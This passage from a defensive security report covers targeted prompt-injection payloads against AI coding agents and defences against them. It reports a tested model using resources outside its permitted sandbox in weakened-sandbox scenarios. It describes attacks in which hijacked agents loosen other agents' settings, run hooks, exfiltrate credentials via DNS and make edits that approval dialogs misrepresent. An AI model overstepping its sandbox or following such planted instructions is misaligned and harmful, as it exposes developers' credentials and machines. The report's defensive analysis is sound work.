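| The agent loosens its own or another agent's restrictions | Settings files that the agent cannot write |
| A program reads passwords and private files | Isolation from the developer's computer |
| The program fetches more instructions or uploads what it found | Restricted network access |
| The attacker uses a stolen credential later | Short-lived credentials |
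| The attacker plants the payload in other projects | Protected repository branches |

#### Settings

Blocking agents from writing to settings files would have stopped three of AgentHopper's four branches. The protection has to cover the settings of every agent on the computer, since one agent can otherwise loosen another's restrictions. The defender needs a list of installed agents but doesn't have to guess which one the attacker chose.

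Write protection doesn't help when the harmful settings arrive with the project, as Miasma's hooks did. Central management can help in products that support it, because an administrator can set rules that a project's files can't override, such as a ban on hooks and tool servers that the company hasn't approved. These rules don't protect a developer who installs another agent without telling the administrator.

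#### Isolation and network access

Isolation means running the agent in a container or virtual machine that has no access to the rest of the developer's computer. The harness should run inside it too, because a sandbox that covers only the model's commands may leave hooks unsandboxed.

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes two barriers in Claude Code's design, one around files and one around network connections. The surrounding software enforces both, so they don't depend on the model following an instruction. Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control.

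A weak sandbox can fail even without an attacker. In Anthropic's tests of deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5 used resources outside its permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for newer models. The tests left out the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in everyday use.

A program isolated in a container can still steal any credential the developer puts inside it. It can also change project files that another agent later opens on the developer's computer, so every agent on a shared project should run in isolation.

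Restricting network access can stop an agent from reaching a malicious server and a program from uploading stolen data. The restriction has to cover DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let a hijacked agent leak secrets through DNS lookups. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025.

A network rule that allows a site usually allows everything the site offers. Miasma uploaded stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories. Developers often need GitHub, and a rule that allowed it in general would have let these uploads through.

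#### Credentials and repository branches

Short-lived credentials give an attacker less time to use a stolen one. Florescu suspects that the worm stole his GitHub token some time before the attack on his projects. If so, a token that lasted a few hours would have expired by then. A short lifetime wouldn't have helped if the worm used the token within seconds of stealing it. Giving each token access to only one project would limit the damage in both cases.

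Nobody can change a repository's protected branches without meeting certain conditions, such as getting a colleague's approval. Branch protection could have stopped Miasma's direct changes to the main branches of Florescu's five repositories, unless his account was exempt. It wouldn't have stopped the changes to side branches unless it covered those too. Approval also helps only if the reviewer notices a harmful settings file among ordinary changes.

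Branch protection helps the next developer but comes too late for the first victim, whose computer has already run the program by the time the attacker tries to spread the payload.

### Approval dialogs that show the real effect

An approval dialog can stop any branch of a targeted payload, because the developer can judge the action without finding the instruction behind it. This works only if the dialog appears before the action happens and describes it correctly.

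*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, reports that six coding agents failed to meet one or both of these conditions. Wiz made a project file so that any change to it would instead alter a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer.

| Agent | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An option to undo the change after the agent had made it | AWS fixed it |
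| Claude Code | A request to edit the harmless file | Anthropic rejected the report, but current versions show a warning |
| Augment | No dialog | Augment acknowledged the report but had released no fix |
| Cursor | A proposed edit to the harmless file | Cursor fixed it |
| Google Antigravity | A request that named the harmless file | Google fixed it |
| Windsurf | Buttons to accept or reject a change that the agent had already made | The vendor acknowledged the report but had released no fix |

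In Claude Code's case, the model had identified the real file in its reasoning, but the harness didn't pass this on to the developer.

Anthropic told Wiz that the case was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to withstand, because the developer had trusted the folder when starting Claude Code and had then approved the edit. Wiz finds this position coherent but objects that people can't give informed consent if the approval dialog names the wrong file. Wiz's objection is the stronger argument, because a developer who trusts a folder still doesn't know where a particular edit will go. TrustFall raised a similar problem with the trust dialog.

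Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about redirected files in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists the affected version as 2.1.42, a later release, which conflicts with Anthropic's account. The Hacker News, a security news site, found no sign that attackers had used the method. It also says that Adversa AI had published the same kind of flaw in May, in a group of agents that included GitHub Copilot.

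Wiz recommends that an agent work out the real destination before asking the developer for approval, warn them if that destination is outside the project, and change nothing until they agree. These rules don't depend on the wording of a payload or on which agent it names.

#### Showing what a command will run

A dialog can name the right command without showing what it will do. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI vulnerability research programme. They asked Claude Code to set up a project that contained no malicious code. Claude Code hit an error and ran the command the project recommended as a fix, which started a script that fetched and ran the attacker's instructions.

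One proposed defence is for agents to show the developer what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script fetches. The harness would have to run the same copy of the fetched material that it showed the developer. If it fetched the material again after approval, the server could send a harmless version for the preview and the payload afterwards.

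The proposal is sound in principle but difficult to implement fully. A script's next step may not be determined until it is running, and an ordinary installation can involve thousands of lines that no developer will read. Anthropic acknowledges that constant requests also make people pay less attention to what they approve. Isolation can reduce the number of requests, because the agent then needs approval only for actions that go beyond fixed limits.

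### After finding a payload that names one agent

A team that deletes the first file it finds can destroy evidence and leave payloads for other agents in place.

1. **Preserve the payload.** Disconnect any affected computer from the network. Copy the file and the project's full history before changing anything, and don't open the project in an agent or an editor that might run it. Record the agent's exact setup. If the payload came from a server, save the full response and the details of the request.
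2. **Look for the other branches.** Read the whole text for instructions to other products, then check every product's folder on every branch of the repository. Check any scripts that choose an action according to the agent or the computer. If a server was involved, request the same material under other agent names from an isolated computer.
3. **Check every agent used on the project.** This includes agents that the payload doesn't name, because one agent may have changed another's settings. Look for new hooks, tool servers, saved approvals and trusted folders in both the project and the developers' private settings. The Hacker News also advises checking the files that run when a terminal opens and those that control remote login. They sit outside the project, so its change history won't show them.
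4. **Replace exposed credentials.** First remove any program that reacts when a stolen credential stops working, as the file-deleting service in Hades did. If the team can't be sure it has removed everything, it should rebuild the computer.
5. **Warn the others who may be at risk.** Tell everyone who has downloaded the project, whichever agent they use, and report each branch to the vendor of the product it targets.

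### Must the defender know which branch will fire?

The table applies when the defender has set up each defence correctly. The first two rows list the narrow measures that targeted payloads defeat most easily.

| Defence | Must the defender know the branch? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Test run in one agent | Yes | Every branch for another agent |
| Fix for one product's flaw | Yes | Branches that use other flaws or products |
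| Text filter | No, if it reads what the agent receives | Unfamiliar wording, and hooks |
| Security instructions such as SkillShield's | No, but they work much better if the defender knows the kind of attack | Attacks the model fails to recognise, and hooks |
| Model training | No | Attacks on less resistant models, and hooks |
| SkillSentry | No, if the skill reveals the condition and the test can meet it | Conditions on the agent's identity, and payloads from a real server |
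| Comparison across identities | No, but the target must be among the identities | Generic payloads, and servers that recognise the test |
| Hiding identity | No | Generic payloads, and files for each product |
| Settings that the agent cannot write | No, if they cover every installed agent | Harmful settings that arrive with the project |
| Centrally managed settings | No, if they cover every installed agent | Actions that the central rules allow |
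| Isolation | No | Theft or damage inside the isolated area |
| Restricted network access | No | Misuse of permitted sites |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Immediate use of a stolen credential |
| Protected branches | No | Unprotected branches, and changes that a reviewer misses |
| Approval dialogs | No, if they show the real effect before it happens | Careless approvals, and hooks in a trusted folder |
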